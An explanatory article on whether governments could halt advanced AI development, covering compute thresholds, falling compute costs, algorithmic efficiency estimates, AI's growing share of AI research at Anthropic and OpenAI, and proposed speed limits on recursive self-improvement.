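# Can the development of advanced AI be halted? Hidden training, cheaper computing and the prospects of a ban

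## What would halting AI mean, and why is it said to be impossible?

A halt to advanced AI would be a rule, agreed among governments or forced by some on others, that stops anyone from building AI systems more capable than existing ones. Calls for a halt go back at least to 2023. They have multiplied in 2026, now that AI systems do part of the work of building their successors, and so have claims that a halt is impossible. Much of the dispute comes from treating three separate questions as one: whether governments could enforce a halt for a few years, whether they could enforce one for decades, and whether they would agree to one at all. Several people in the debate answer yes to one of these questions and no to another, which is consistent.

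### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model, one at or near the highest level of ability yet reached, consists of a program and an enormous set of numbers that determine what the program does with its input. A training run, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers in two stages. In pretraining, the developer's computers have the model predict what comes next in a passage of text, measure the error, and adjust every number slightly to reduce it, repeating this over trillions of words. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. Post-training adjusts the same numbers further, using examples of good answers and tasks where the model makes many attempts and a score determines which ones to reinforce. This is why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that such models are "grown rather than built". Inference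 means running the finished model each time someone uses it.

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, that it uses. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, written FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, a chip common enough to be used as a standard unit in this field, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. A run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take one H100 some 300 years, or 10,000 of them about twelve days, if the chips worked at full speed throughout, which in practice they don't. Proposals for regulating AI often use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals. The four that give figures would prohibit training outright at thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

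Proposals to halt AI count computation because it requires hardware that a government can look for when it wants to know who is training large models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) names compute, data and algorithms as the primary drivers of AI progress. Of these, only compute has to be in a physical place, since data and algorithms can be sent as files. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants AI development stopped, an H100 chip costs around $30,000 and draws about as much power as an average American home. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, so one site can use as much electricity as a small city, and training a top model occupies the chips for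 months. Only a few firms, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, can fabricate the chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, as big as a school bus, that is needed to produce the high-end ones.

Inspectors would have something to look for as long as training takes a lot of computing power. But a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same ability with fewer FLOP. Mixture-of-experts designs, for example, use only some of the model's parameters for each word. Every such gain in algorithmic efficiency shrinks the training runs that inspectors would be searching for. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training one, so a rule about training runs does little about a finished model that someone has already copied.

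### Halts, pauses, pacing and bans

Pacing means slowing the advance of frontier AI without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow down, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A pause stops the advance for a set time. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, describes a simple version. Companies have to spend all their compute on inference, so the public keeps the models it has and nobody trains better ones. The group also has a larger scheme called Plan A. As Gan (2026) summarises it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

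A halt has no set end date, though it may have a condition for restarting. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) focuses more on the ability to halt than on halting itself. Governments would put the means for a coordinated halt in place before they needed it.

A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, looks narrower than any of these. The campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) calls for one in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. Such a ban could conceivably be permanent and still allow all AI short of superintelligence. But nobody knows which training run would produce superintelligence. For that reason, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* treats preventing it as equivalent, in practice, to stopping all AI research and development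 for decades.

Views on a halt depend a good deal on how long people think it would have to last. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. Only the first reason, which concerns rivals, bears on feasibility, and none of the three is about hidden training or cheaper computing. MIRI, reasoning from the state of the technology in August 2025, held that governments could enforce a halt if they began soon, and that the task gets harder every month. Its researchers have since drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier,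 Part 2”*, replies that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under Lifland's plan, if the talks fail and China's government seems determined to race, development would resume as slowly as the United States can manage without losing. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

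The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, wrote *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) in a personal capacity. He lists three things that make advanced AI safer to develop: progress on safety itself, the ability to evaluate risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. Restraint gives the other two time to improve. A country or company with a lead can gain a little time alone by slowing down until the others have nearly caught up. Gaining more requires collective restraint, which is hard for rival states because they have no common government over them.

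Restraint also has a downside even when it works perfectly, because it delays the benefits of AI. Carlsmith roughly estimates when a delay would be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, a risk of 0.75% per person. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%, and generously assumes that safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks. A year of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies if one cares about the survival of civilisation, and the higher if one cares about the lives of people now living. Carlsmith thinks delay would easily achieve this for some years, though maybe not for decades. The inputs are guesses, but even with different numbers, early years of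 delay would do more good than later ones, because safety researchers can still make the easy discoveries.

Carlsmith worries more about the practical drawbacks. A regime strong enough to restrain great powers would concentrate power in whoever runs it. Democracies might give up a lead to authoritarian states. An international body that approves the next model would have to inspect it, which means showing the leading developer's secrets to people who may work for its rivals. Carlsmith still supports serious effort towards restraint, but rejects the view that people concerned with AI safety should work only on that.

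### The argument that no halt can hold

The case for impossibility rarely appears whole. Put together from the people who make parts of it, it runs as follows.

1. Developers will go on. AI speeds up its own development and the prize for being ahead is large, so no company or country will stop while a rival might continue.
2. The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, and the human brain, which runs on a minute fraction of a data centre's power, shows that it can fall very far.
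3. Inspectors cannot find small training runs.
4. So no prohibition can last.

Governments and companies mostly rely on the premise about motives. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). August, an auditor of AI systems, makes the point more generally in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026), writing, "No company or country can afford to stop first". In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of the companies describe the same pressure and ask for tools for slowing down.

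Different people put forward the technical premises. Andy Matuschak writes in *Slow down AI* that even if a rule slows training runs, algorithms and hardware go on improving, which makes the rule easier to break. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* attributes the most pessimistic version to Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett (not the Peter Barnett of MIRI). In this version, research moves to countries with fewer rules, human-level AI eventually becomes possible on a personal computer, and by then only a global police state could enforce the ban.

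### Two years and twenty years

The premise about motives applies to a halt of any length, from the first day. If it is true without exception, the technical premises don't matter, because no government will get far enough to test them. But it is less secure than Bessent's phrasing suggests. Carlsmith imagines two countries that could build superintelligence. If yours builds it first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction; if the rival does, the chance is 60%. If the rival is set on racing, you do better to race too. But if the rival holds back, and the risk is only 10% when both hold back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies. Racing then makes sense only if winning is worth that added risk. If it isn't, each side's best move is to do what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, which is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, where each side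 gains by defecting whatever the other does.

So "the Chinese won't pause" is a reason to race only if it is true, and if each government assumes the other won't pause, neither will. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* had complained earlier that people tend to dismiss the whole range of possible slowdowns without thinking much about any of them. Still, for both governments to pause, both would have to believe in the danger. Carlsmith concedes that a leader who thinks the risk is imaginary will race regardless, and Bessent, whose next sentence was that if China pulled ahead "nothing else matters", does not sound as if he is weighing a 40-point risk of extinction.

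The longer a halt lasts, the less compute a rogue developer needs to catch up. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading developer stopped, a rogue developer with a tenth of its compute and access to the same algorithms would catch up after a little over three halvings, or somewhat more than two years. With a hundredth of the compute, it would take about four and a half years. The estimate has a wide margin, from five to fourteen months per halving, so the developer with a tenth of the compute might need anywhere from just under a year and a half to nearly four years. Carlsmith expects the rate to drop during a pause, because fewer people would be working and they would have less compute for experiments, but automated research could raise it.

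If the same rate held for twenty years, thirty halvings would reduce the compute needed by a factof about a billion, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would shrink to ten seconds' work for a single H100. That figure is not credible. The trend has to flatten somewhere, and the brain offers evidence about where. That evidence has almost no bearing on a two-year halt, which depends on how much compute escapes control at the start and how fast methods improve from their present level.

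Even a short halt can be unsafe. Gan models an agreement between a leader and a follower six months behind. Installed compute doubles every six months even while both sides comply, so the later one side cheats, the faster it could make the same progress. At the start of the agreement, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, but after two years it would need less than six. In the worked example, deterring a secret advance costs more than the agreement is worth after month 18.9. Gan describes the inputs as illustrative, and halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8. Ending the production of AI chips as well, which MIRI researchers think is feasible, would remove most of the compute growth that drives this result.

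The premise about small training runs depends on the premise about cheaper computing. As long as a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips to train, as MIRI's authors assumed in 2025, a run small enough to escape notice is also too small to matter much. Such runs will matter a great deal once they are enough to train a powerful model. *Why a research ban?*, from the same supplement, accepts that if powerful AI ever became trainable on consumer hardware, preventive measures would have to become onerous and would fail sooner, and for that reason it wants to restrict research as well as chips. Yet research is the hardest thing to monitor. Carlsmith observes that the United States might satisfy itself that China has built no new data centres and remain quite unsure whether a secret state team is improving algorithms on chips that escaped the count. The surveillance needed to be sure would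 itself be frightening.

Advocates of a halt largely accept the conclusion that no prohibition can last. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, also from the MIRI supplement, answers "No", since researchers would eventually find much more efficient methods or some rogue would get round the ban. The AI Futures Project, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), also thinks that people can only delay superintelligence. They disagree about how much delay would be enough. MIRI wants several decades, long enough for biotechnology to produce people clever enough to handle the problem, and a plan of that length has to hold up against every premise on the list. Carlsmith wants time for safety research on AI systems, much of it done by AI, and judges that a large coalition controlling compute could be reasonably confident of at least a few years. Carlsmith regards the difficulty of restricting algorithmic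 research as a serious and "potentially fatal" barrier to pauses lasting decades.

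## Does AI's role in building AI make a halt harder?

The claim that AI speeds up its own development is the best documented part of the case against a halt. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publish figures on it, and an outside evaluator has examined Anthropic's. But developers could still stop AI research that is moving very fast. To conclude that training will continue, the argument also needs a reason why the speed makes developers less willing to stop, or makes it harder for a government to stop them.

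### How the feedback loop works

To build a frontier model, engineers write the code, set up the machines and monitor the training, while researchers decide which experiments to run and interpret the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company's model, Claude, came to do some of this work. Until 2023 people wrote all the code themselves. Then they began copying short pieces of code from chatbots. From 2025 they used coding agents, models that can act on a computer as well as answer questions, to write and edit whole files. Agents now also run the code and delegate hours of work to other agents.

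One turn of the loop might start with a researcher wondering whether a change to the training method would help. An AI agent writes the code for the change, trains some small models with and without it, fixes whatever crashes and reports which models did better. The company then includes the successful changes in its next large training run. The resulting model is better at writing code and running experiments than the one before, so the next turn goes faster or covers more ideas. If agents also chose the ideas and judged the results, they could design their own successor without people, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic writes that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

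The steps that AI does not speed up limit how fast the whole job can be done. If AI did half of a job instantly but did not speed up the other half, the job would get only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. Once Claude was writing most of the code, human code review became the bottleneck, and the company has since given part of the reviewing to Claude.

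### How much faster research has become

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity. In a March poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, thought this very unlikely. Anthropic also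 expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. An earlier review by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, found that a previous survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging such gains.

Tests with a fixed goal are more informative. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still giving correct results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, and real training runs have not sped up nearly as much. Still, the models were given the same test, and within a year their results went from slightly below a skilled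 person's to far above it.

Claude is weaker at choosing what to do. Anthropic selected 129 moments from real work sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. In another experiment, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed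 97% of the gap, using 800 hours of combined working time and $18,000 of compute. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

In September Anthropic began publishing regular figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. Claude collaborates with people on more than 90% of the work and does none of it fully autonomously.

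OpenAI's figures are similarly uneven. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that agents finished an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours unaided in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. An agent that fails half its tasks can still save a lot of time if people can quickly identify the failures.

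Unlike the evidence above, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures whether the models themselves are improving faster. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace.

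The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brings about as much progress as two years did before. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

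METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Its tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, which would be the most useful part for judging whether the acceleration will continue. The full version might not settle the question, since METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.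 Anthropic told METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, a written account of how one company does research could help another to catch up even if it obtained no chips from that company.

How much of the acceleration comes from AI matters for a halt, because the rest comes from things that governments may find easier to control. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view with which some colleagues disagree, works out what eight times as much code could mean. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that their output is proportional to the square root of the code they produce multiplied by the square root of everything else they do. With eight times the code and no change in the rest, output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. But research also uses compute, to run the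 experiments. Kwa borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

pace of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for research)^0.45

If labour becomes 2.8 times as productive and compute stays the same, progress is about 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace, labour would have to be 3.5 times as productive. All these figures are lower if AI writes wordier code than people do, as it seems to have done in a METR trial in early 2025.

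Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the same formula to dispute METR's 80% estimate. When a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments, since ideas are worth little until they are tested. Once Tadepalli counts that extra compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because on Tadepalli's account AI is also why the company wants the extra compute. If this is right, the acceleration would have been smaller had the company been unable to get that compute.

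### From faster research to continued training

AI's role in building AI could keep training going most directly by raising the reward for whoever does not stop. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rival and stops alone for a year. If the rival continues at the old pace, the company ends the year six months behind. If the rival is progressing at twice the old pace, as METR thinks Anthropic is, it makes two years' worth of progress, and the company ends up eighteen months behind, measured at the old pace. The rival also has better models to use in the next year's research, so the gap may keep growing. Anthropic describes the incentive to defect quietly from an agreed pause as enormous, because whoever continues "could inherit the lead".

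This is a good argument against stopping alone for long, but a much weaker one against stopping together, since nobody would then fall behind. Anthropic writes that it would expect to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The acceleration also brings forward whatever dangers there are. Amodei gives this as the first of two reasons for slowing down, and thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If we apply this to Carlsmith's example of two countries deciding whether to race, the loop makes winning more valuable but also leaves the winner less time to make the result safe.

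If a halt only caps the size of training runs, AI agents could also get around it by finding methods that get more out of a run of the permitted size. METR found that training compute does not explain the recent acceleration, so a cap on the growth of training runs might have left most of it unaffected. Claude is already far better than people at tasks like speeding up training code within fixed limits.

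But the search for better methods needs chips to run both the AI agents and their experiments. Greenblatt's formula gives a rough idea of the effect. If people do all the research and a government cuts the compute available for their experiments to a tenth, the pace falls to a little over a third of what it was (0.1^0.45 ≈ 0.35). If AI agents do all the research, the same cut also removes nine tenths of the researchers, and the pace falls to a tenth. So the more of the work AI takes over, the more a shortage of chips slows research. Nobody has tested the formula under a tenfold cut, and agents that come to need less compute would offset some of the slowdown. Even so, the dependence on chips is real. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, and the heaviest users used as much as $23,000, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run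 checks*. Tadepalli concludes that regulation should restrict the compute that companies use for research, which a threshold on single training runs does not limit.

Few people can advance frontier AI, so a government enforcing a ban could keep track of where they work. If agents can do their work, a hidden project needs fewer of these researchers, which leaves fewer people who might reveal it. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. It imagines a future in which a company of a hundred people does the work of 10,000 or 100,000.

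For now such a project would still need good people. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and the agents succeed 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models, so a small secret team could not leave that job to them. If the team rents agents from a company, the company can see what they are doing, and if it runs its own copy of a model, it needs its own chips, which governments could try to find. Even so, watching people will become less useful as the agents improve, and this seems the hardest to reverse of all the ways that AI's role in building AI weakens a halt. Lists of researchers could still help governments in the next year or two, but a halt meant to last for decades could not depend on them.

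Finally, existing models could go on doing research during a halt on training. In the simple pause that the AI Futures Project describes, companies use all their compute for inference, which would leave a great deal of capacity for this research. Agents could propose new methods and write the code to try them throughout the pause. Progress might then jump when the pause ended or somebody broke it, because developers would have a stock of ideas ready to try.

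The size of the jump would depend on how much of research consists of having ideas. Anthropic's experience suggests that ideas are already plentiful, since its employees, working with the new models, come up with far more than the company can pursue. The shortage is in the means of testing them. A halt that stopped experimental training as well as large runs would therefore leave many proposals untested, most of them probably useless. Agents could still do a good deal by reasoning and by testing code on existing models.

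A government might also forbid the use of existing models for research that makes AI more capable. Anthropic's internal monitoring shows that screening agents' work on a large scale is practical. Its system checks every action an agent takes before allowing it, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. But sorting research by its purpose is harder than spotting a forbidden action. Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in a sample week in July, or 12% for research carried out by AI. It counted compute that served safety and capability equally as capability work, but under a ban a company would have a strong incentive to count it as safety work. Governments could turn the models off altogether, but that would prevent AI from doing safety research while capabilities stand still, which is one reason many supporters want a pause.

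### Before and after full automation

Most of these replies are stronger today than they will be once AI can do all the work of building AI. Anthropic expects that if its systems become capable of full recursive self-improvement, the pace of progress will depend entirely on the availability of compute or on how quickly the systems find more efficient methods. A stolen copy of such a model could do the work of a research department, so nobody would need to recruit experts or spend years training them. Enforcement would then have to rely almost entirely on rules about chips, and each uncounted chip would be worth more to its owner than it is now. A halt therefore has a better chance of holding if it is made before full automation than after.

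There may not be much time to arrange a halt before AI research is automated. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's own figures that Claude will lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. This is a rough method, since the curve began at only 1% in March, and the last few per cent of the work may be the hardest to automate. But recent forecasts have underestimated progress. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic notes that the systems for verifying earlier arms agreements took decades to build.

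It may also be hard to tell how close full automation is. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance, and that almost all the evidence comes from what companies choose to release. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and automation of research is a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic's public risk report of August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The unpublished version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below twofold and allowed that the true figure might plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa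 (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Using one of the indicators in that version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing said only that the company "may imminently meet" that threshold. Although the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless for safety, it would matter a lot under an agreement that required a company to stop at 2 and let the company do the measuring.

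### A speed limit on the loop

One proposal would slow the use of AI to build more capable AI while leaving training legal. In November 2026, Amodei suggested five principles for American legislation, including speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement". A developer that finished a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for research into more capable models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment.

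The wait gives people time to examine a model before it helps to shape its successor. It also limits how quickly models can build on one another. If each model must wait 14 days before it can contribute to the next, at most 26 models can follow one another in this way in a year. With a 60-day wait the maximum is six, and with 90 days it is four. At present the shorter wait has little effect. If a company finishes a better model every 100 days, a 14-day rule means that its researchers work with the older model for 14 of those days. Under a 90-day rule they do so for 90 days, so they are nearly always a generation behind. If automation cut the interval between models to a month, even a 14-day wait would take up about half of it. The limit therefore restrains a company most when models follow one another very quickly, which is the situation that worries Amodei.

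A waiting period would not hold AI at its present level, because older models could keep doing research, people could keep having ideas, and training runs could keep growing. A developer might also improve a model in many small steps and argue that none of them produced a new model, so a law would have to define how much improvement restarts the waiting period.

Enforcement would depend on seeing inside the companies because research by a finished model, unlike a large training run, looks much like any other use of the model. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators, including METR, work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. He calls this the key step in making any commitment to pacing verifiable, and Anthropic has begun to do it voluntarily. These evaluators could confirm that a company in San Francisco had left a new model unused for 90 days. But before accepting the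 same limit, the American and Chinese governments would each want equally good evidence about the other country's laboratories, and neither has yet agreed to let in the other's inspectors.

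## How fast is the computing needed for a given ability falling?

Much of the research that AI agents have taken over aims to get more out of the same chips, and people who think a halt impossible expect this research to put advanced AI within almost anybody's reach. How soon depends on trends that move at very different speeds. Chips are performing more operations per dollar and per watt, and researchers are finding methods that reach the same ability with fewer operations, which is called algorithmic efficiency. Better chips reduce the money and electricity a training run needs but not its FLOP count, which only better methods reduce.

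### Cheaper and more efficient chips

Hardware trends are the easiest to estimate. Analysts list chips by release date, divide each chip's speed by its price or power draw, and fit a curve to the results. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that operations per dollar improve by about 30% a year. Estimates for the leading AI chips suggest that operations per watt grow by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6 a year. At those rates, the price of an operation takes about 17 years to fall a hundredfold, and the electricity it uses takes 10 to 14 years.

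Such figures depend on which operations one counts, as Nvidia's specifications show. The A100 chip of 2020 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws up to 400 watts. The H100, announced 22 months later, performs 989 trillion and draws up to 700 watts. Operations per watt therefore rose 1.8-fold, or about 1.4 times a year. But the H100 can also train with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and which it processes twice as fast. If those operations count equally, the gain is about twofold a year. The gap between formats is growing. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs on the forum LessWrong, writes in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that Nvidia's new Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A rule that sets a threshold in FLOP would have to specify the number format.

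Hardware can also get more expensive, as it has in 2026 because demand from AI data centres has made memory scarce. AI chips need a lot of fast memory, so operations per dollar can stand still or fall for a while even as the chips get faster. The shortage raises costs for someone who starts buying now, but makes no difference to someone who already owns the chips. It doesn't change how many operations an ability requires, and new memory factories would presumably end it.

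### Better methods

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing the compute used to train systems of equal ability from different years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) did this for image recognition. Matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, which means efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year. It was unclear whether other AI tasks followed the same trend.

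For some time, the standard figure for language models was a 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which Carlsmith uses. They fitted a curve to records of how well models of different sizes and dates predicted text, and estimated that the computing needed for a given ability halved every eight months. That is a nearly threefold reduction each year, with a margin of error from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

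Predicting text well is not quite the same as being able to do things, and tests of ability have their own problem. Models soon score close to 100% on them, so no single test covers many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining 38 tests and 179 models into one scale. They assumed that each model has a single capability score and each test a difficulty, and chose the numbers that best reproduced 1,324 actual results. They then related capability to training compute:

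capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b is how good the methods are. Finding k requires models that differ in size but share the same recipe, as three generations of Meta's LLaMA models did. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute raises capability by about 0.39. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a year of better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

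This sixfold figure is the best central estimate available, but it is weak. The full range across the three families runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. LLaMA gives fivefold, LLaMA 2 fourfold and LLaMA 3.1 twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the last figure but do not know what is wrong with it. Without it, the estimate is closer to fourfold or fivefold than to sixfold. But the central estimate rose to ninefold when they followed the models with the most efficient methods at each date instead of the most capable ones.

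### Has the fall sped up in 2026?

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the perplexity of the company's models after pretraining alone, a figure companies normally keep secret. A model with a perplexity of four is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better for both. Pachocki thinks the intelligence that other training methods harness comes from prediction, and he wants developers to adopt perplexity as a shared measure.

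*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give speedups of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

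Loss also drops when a developer uses more compute, so the faster fall in loss does not show that compute requirements are now falling seven times as fast. Suppose, to invent a figure, that ten times the compute lowers loss on this code by 0.1. A fall of 0.156 would then be equivalent to using 36 times the compute. If OpenAI had meanwhile made its training runs ten times larger, better methods would account for only the remaining factor of 3.6. A proper estimate requires knowing how much loss on this code actually falls as compute grows, and how much compute was used to train each model.

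There is a good case that larger runs and delayed work explain much of the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI fixed a problem, used up a backlog of research and caught up. Gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but thinks METR should have listed it as the default explanation. Anthropic's loss gives gw some support. Techkoll reports that it also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because it had never stopped falling.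 The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small.

Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the two models score 1.77 and 2.51, and by their formula, closing that gap with GPT-4o's methods would take about 80 times the compute. This overstates the computing saved, because o3 got the higher score at a setting where it works through a problem at length before answering, which takes extra computing for every question.

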